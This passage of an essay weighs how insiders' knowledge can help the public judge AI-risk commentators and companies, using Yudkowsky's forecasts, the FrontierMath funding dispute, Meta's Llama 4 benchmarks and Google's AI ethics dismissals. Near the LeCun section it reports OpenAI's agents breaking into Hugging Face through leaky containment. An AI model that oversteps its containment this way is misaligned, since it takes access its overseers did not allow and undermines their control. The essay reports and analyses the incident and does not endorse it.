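The first two predictions were clearly wrong. One of Yudkowsky's defenders compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay that anyone might have written. Garfinkel replied that hardly anyone that age concludes that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, then founds an organisation and spends years trying to prevent it. The old forecast also closely resembled Yudkowsky's 2022 forecast about AI.

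The 2016 example is weaker. The theorems show that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if they were maximising some quantity. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, had objected that almost any behaviour fits this description, so little follows about how an AI would behave. After the discussion, Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky's use of the theorems could be read more charitably and said he might drop the example.

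In a dialogue published in 2021, some months before Garfinkel's post, Yudkowsky made fun of the dates in his 1999 forecasts, but credited his younger self with being wrong clearly enough to notice. He had also written a series of essays about his youthful errors. Garfinkel thought they mostly explained why Yudkowsky had taken so long to worry about alignment, and did not address why his dates had been wrong.

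Garfinkel described his examples of Yudkowsky's mistakes as cherry-picked, and later admitted that he should have explained how he found them. He had read old papers and mailing lists and picked the cases that came to mind. A list made this way can show that someone has been confidently wrong, but not how often. Garfinkel also conceded that he had not really shown how to weigh the mistakes against Yudkowsky's long experience.

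### Who won the 2008 debate

The third example comes from Yudkowsky's long debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers having a deep insight and building "a brain in a box in a basement", which would then rapidly improve itself. Hanson thought computing power and accumulated knowledge would matter more.

Researchers who knew the subject argued about forecasting track records in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022). Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky had clearly done better than Hanson on how soon AI would become important, since Hanson's methods had given a timeline of about 300 years. But Christiano thought the idea of nine people taking over the world looked even less likely than it had in 2008, because AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts.

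Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum hosting the discussion, disagreed. He argued that in software, teams of about ten people often outperform much larger ones, and he expected such teams to keep advancing AI. Ten months later, another member counted almost 300 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka agreed that this was evidence against him and said he had become less confident in small teams. Even someone who can't follow a debate about computing power can see that he revised his view in response to evidence.

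Jotto999 had written that Yudkowsky "claimed" to have a great forecasting record. Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the discussion that the quotations didn't support this, and Jotto999 changed the word to "implied".

### What his colleagues agreed on

Christiano had discussed AI with Yudkowsky for years and agrees that powerful AI could well take control from humanity permanently. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that Yudkowsky makes confident assertions much stronger than his arguments support. He thought that people with Yudkowsky's views had seldom engaged productively with those who disagreed, and that many of Yudkowsky's predictions were too far in the future for anyone to assess his record. He offered to make competing forecasts on any question Yudkowsky chose.

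Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. AI did reach it, so Longterm Wiki marks Yudkowsky's side as correct. The likelihood ratio in his favour is only a little above 2, but Christiano had expected to do slightly better than him on such questions.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI who had debated Yudkowsky at length, wrote in a comment on Christiano's post that Yudkowsky could not justify his level of confidence. Yudkowsky had often said during their debate that he found his key ideas hard to explain, and Ngo thought that somebody who understood them well enough to be so sure would have found it easier. Ngo still disliked Garfinkel's post. He called Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and said that a mixed record is "the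 price of entry" for people who break new ground.

Kokotajlo took a similar view in the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He ranked Yudkowsky among the ten people in the world most worth deferring to about AGI, but also called him overconfident and said Yudkowsky didn't seem to listen to other people or understand their positions well.

Christiano, Ngo and Kokotajlo disagree about how much respect Yudkowsky's record deserves, but they all think he is too sure of himself. A stranger can reasonably rely on them about this, because they share much of his worry about AI and so had no obvious reason to undermine him. Their opinion of whether his technical arguments are sloppy is harder for a stranger to use, because it depends on specialist knowledge and other specialists dispute it.

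Ngo suggested a way to weigh an overconfident expert's estimate. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the ideas behind a research project and everyone else puts the chance at 10%. A listener could halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, then give it 30% of the weight and the others' figure 70%. The result is about 20% (0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%), twice what the listener would otherwise have believed. Ngo thought this difference was too small to change many decisions, and that it mattered more whether Yudkowsky had identified the right ideas.

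Shah replied that people who decide where money goes need the numbers too. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing other extinction-level disasters matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it matters in half of them. Shah's point also applies to a senator. But Shah had only heard the 99.99% figure secondhand, and he became less sure that Yudkowsky believed it when someone who knew Yudkowsky better doubted it.

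### What a small community can miss

Some of Yudkowsky's colleagues had kept their disagreements to themselves. One researcher commented on Christiano's post that he had privately made his own list of objections to Yudkowsky, which largely matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky replied, "Why privately?!" and asked whether people had been worried about how others would react to their disagreement until Christiano spoke up. If they had been, outsiders who looked for public criticism before June 2022 would have overestimated Yudkowsky's support.

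Members of the community also depend on one another for jobs and grants. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has given MIRI millions of dollars. According to Forlini, he sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. All this is public, and none of it shows that anyone has behaved badly. But a researcher who criticises a colleague may be criticising a friend of the person who decides on the researcher's next grant, and an outsider can't tell how often this keeps people quiet.

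Shared beliefs are harder to notice than shared funders. Garfinkel acknowledged that the people who spend years thinking about AI risk may overestimate it, because those who find the arguments unconvincing tend to leave the subject. Yudkowsky's colleagues can readily see that he is more confident than they are, but would find it harder to tell if the whole group were too confident.

### The FrontierMath contract

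The clearest case of a broken understanding among people close to AI safety involves FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on the benchmark, up from a previous best of 2.0%. The Decoder reported that Epoch then disclosed OpenAI's involvement in the fifth revision of its paper, in a footnote thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

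More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. In January 2025 a contractor wrote in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that Epoch had not told them who was paying, even after the December announcement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use them.

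The contractor knew firsthand what Epoch told contributors but had only heard from others that OpenAI had the problems and answers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed most of what the contractor had heard. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see all the solutions except those to a set of 50. Epoch was still finalising that set, so it could not yet have used those problems to check the December score.

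Epoch also explained that its contract barred it from publicly naming OpenAI as its sponsor without permission, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. But Epoch admitted that the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work. It could have let readers assume that the contract was the only reason for its silence.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, acknowledged that Epoch had made mistakes. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to their work before they took part, and to disclose sponsors publicly. It now publishes a list of its funders. According to Epoch AI's *Our funding*, Coefficient Giving has given it about $48 million since 2022, including $70,000 granted two months after the dispute to improve FrontierMath.

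OpenAI's critics called the affair "manipulative and disgraceful", a phrase Meyer (2025) used in his headline. They worried that OpenAI could have trained o3 on the problems. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to, which is weaker than a written promise. The contributors could testify that Epoch had left them uninformed, but only people at OpenAI could know whether the company had kept its word.

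### Yann LeCun and Meta

LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta, where he founded its AI research laboratory. In November 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) reported that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave and start a company.

In an interview with the *Financial Times* soon afterwards, LeCun accused Meta of misleading people about Llama 4, a language model it released in April 2025. He said the results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* also quotes him as saying that Mark Zuckerberg was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved.

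But LeCun had not worked on Llama 4, which a separate product team built. The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role* reports that he had written a few weeks earlier that his only part in the Llama models was a "very indirect" role in the first and pushing for the open release of the second. He had also stopped leading the research laboratory in 2018, according to Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Meta's Llama 1–4 Ownership and Llama 2 Open-Source Role* (2025). As a senior colleague of the people he accused, he may still have heard how they produced the results.

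LeCun also had reasons to be annoyed. Meta had made Alexandr Wang, then 28, his boss, and he thought Wang had no research experience. LeCun was starting a company based on a different kind of AI, which learns partly from video, so he stood to gain if people thought less of language models.

Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier blamed discrepancies in Llama 4's results on differences between the cloud services that ran it, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. He also denied that Meta had trained the model on test questions, but LeCun's accusation was a different one. Outside evidence supports LeCun on one point, because in April 2025 LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, complained that Meta had not made clear enough that its entry was a version of Llama 4 customised to please voters.

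His account is a good reason to want independent tests of any company's models, but it doesn't support his opinion that extinction is nothing to worry about. A company that adjusts its scores to impress customers might do the same with a safety test, which would make AI more dangerous.

LeCun's response to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face has a similar problem, because he has never worked at OpenAI and is interpreting the incident as an outside expert. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the barriers meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI companies don't understand computer security. An OpenAI safety researcher said much the same that week, but gave it as a main reason why AI might do "great harm to the world". LeCun thinks better engineering would easily prevent such incidents, so people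 can agree about how careless the companies are and still disagree about how much danger follows.

Knowing another expert well does not always resolve a disagreement about AI risk. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto in the late 1980s, and the two have known each other for almost forty years. Few people are in a better position to judge each other's ability and sincerity, but they still disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI.

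### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which criticised large language models for their energy use, the prejudices they reproduced from their training text and their ability to produce convincing nonsense. Google was developing such models. That November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it.

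Gebru answered that she would remove her name if Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper. Otherwise, she said, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately. She says she never resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said the authors had submitted the paper for review only a day before their deadline and ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased.

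Other researchers at Google could compare Dean's explanation with their own experience. Nicolas Le Roux, who worked in its Montreal office, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Only an insider would know this, and it suggests that Google held Gebru to an unusual standard. It doesn't prove that managers wanted to suppress her criticism, because a paper about Google's own products might well get closer attention.

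Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and sex discrimination and about Google's treatment of Gebru. Both accounts could be true, as with the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026. Outsiders have never seen the files, so they can't judge how serious the breach was.

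The two women learned a great deal at Google about how a company treats research that criticises its products. In 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, they and two of their co-authors replied that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts people from harm that companies are already causing. Their experience at Google is much better evidence that companies are causing harm than that talk of an apocalypse distracts people from it. A company that gets rid of people who study bias might also get rid of people who study how to keep control of AI, whether the risk of extinction is large or small.

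### Sceptics who work alone

People usually judge Gary Marcus by what he publishes, but he has also run businesses, including Geometric Intelligence, an AI start-up that he and his co-founders sold to Uber in 2016. His former partners and employees would know whether he listened to engineers who disagreed with him, and whether he was as sure in private as he is in his newsletter. Strangers would find this useful, but it wouldn't show whether language models can lead to AGI.

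Outsiders can judge some sceptics from public information, without having met them. The commentator Ed Zitron said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company". *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* compares this with Meta's accounts, in which revenue grew by 22% in 2024 and again in 2025.

### Contracts and arguments

The dispute about FrontierMath took weeks to clear up, whereas people have argued about Yudkowsky's record for years. Once Epoch explained the terms of its contract, everyone could compare them with what it had told the mathematicians. No document can settle the dispute about Yudkowsky, because his critics are comparing his confidence with their own opinion of his arguments.

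Companies publish safety policies, sign agreements with employees and make statements to regulators, and a lawsuit can force their executives to answer questions under oath. Independent researchers and commentators make far fewer commitments that anyone could catch them breaking. Much of the firsthand knowledge that sceptics have made public is also about companies, such as LeCun's about Meta and Gebru's about Google. The public can therefore use local discrimination to learn more about lab leaders than about the people who warn against them or those who dismiss the warnings.

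This makes it easy to compare the groups unfairly. In sworn testimony, former colleagues have accused Altman of dishonesty, and nobody has done that to Marcus or Yudkowsky. But neither of them has been through a trial like Altman's, so the lack of such testimony is only weak evidence in their favour, as it is for Google DeepMind's leaders.

As in the earlier example about silent employees, colleagues' silence is only weak evidence that a commentator is honest. Suppose only four people work closely enough with him to know that he misrepresents evidence, and each has a 5% chance of saying so publicly within a year. There is then an 81% chance that all four stay silent. A reader who initially saw a 50% chance that he misrepresents evidence should lower it only to 45% after a year of silence.
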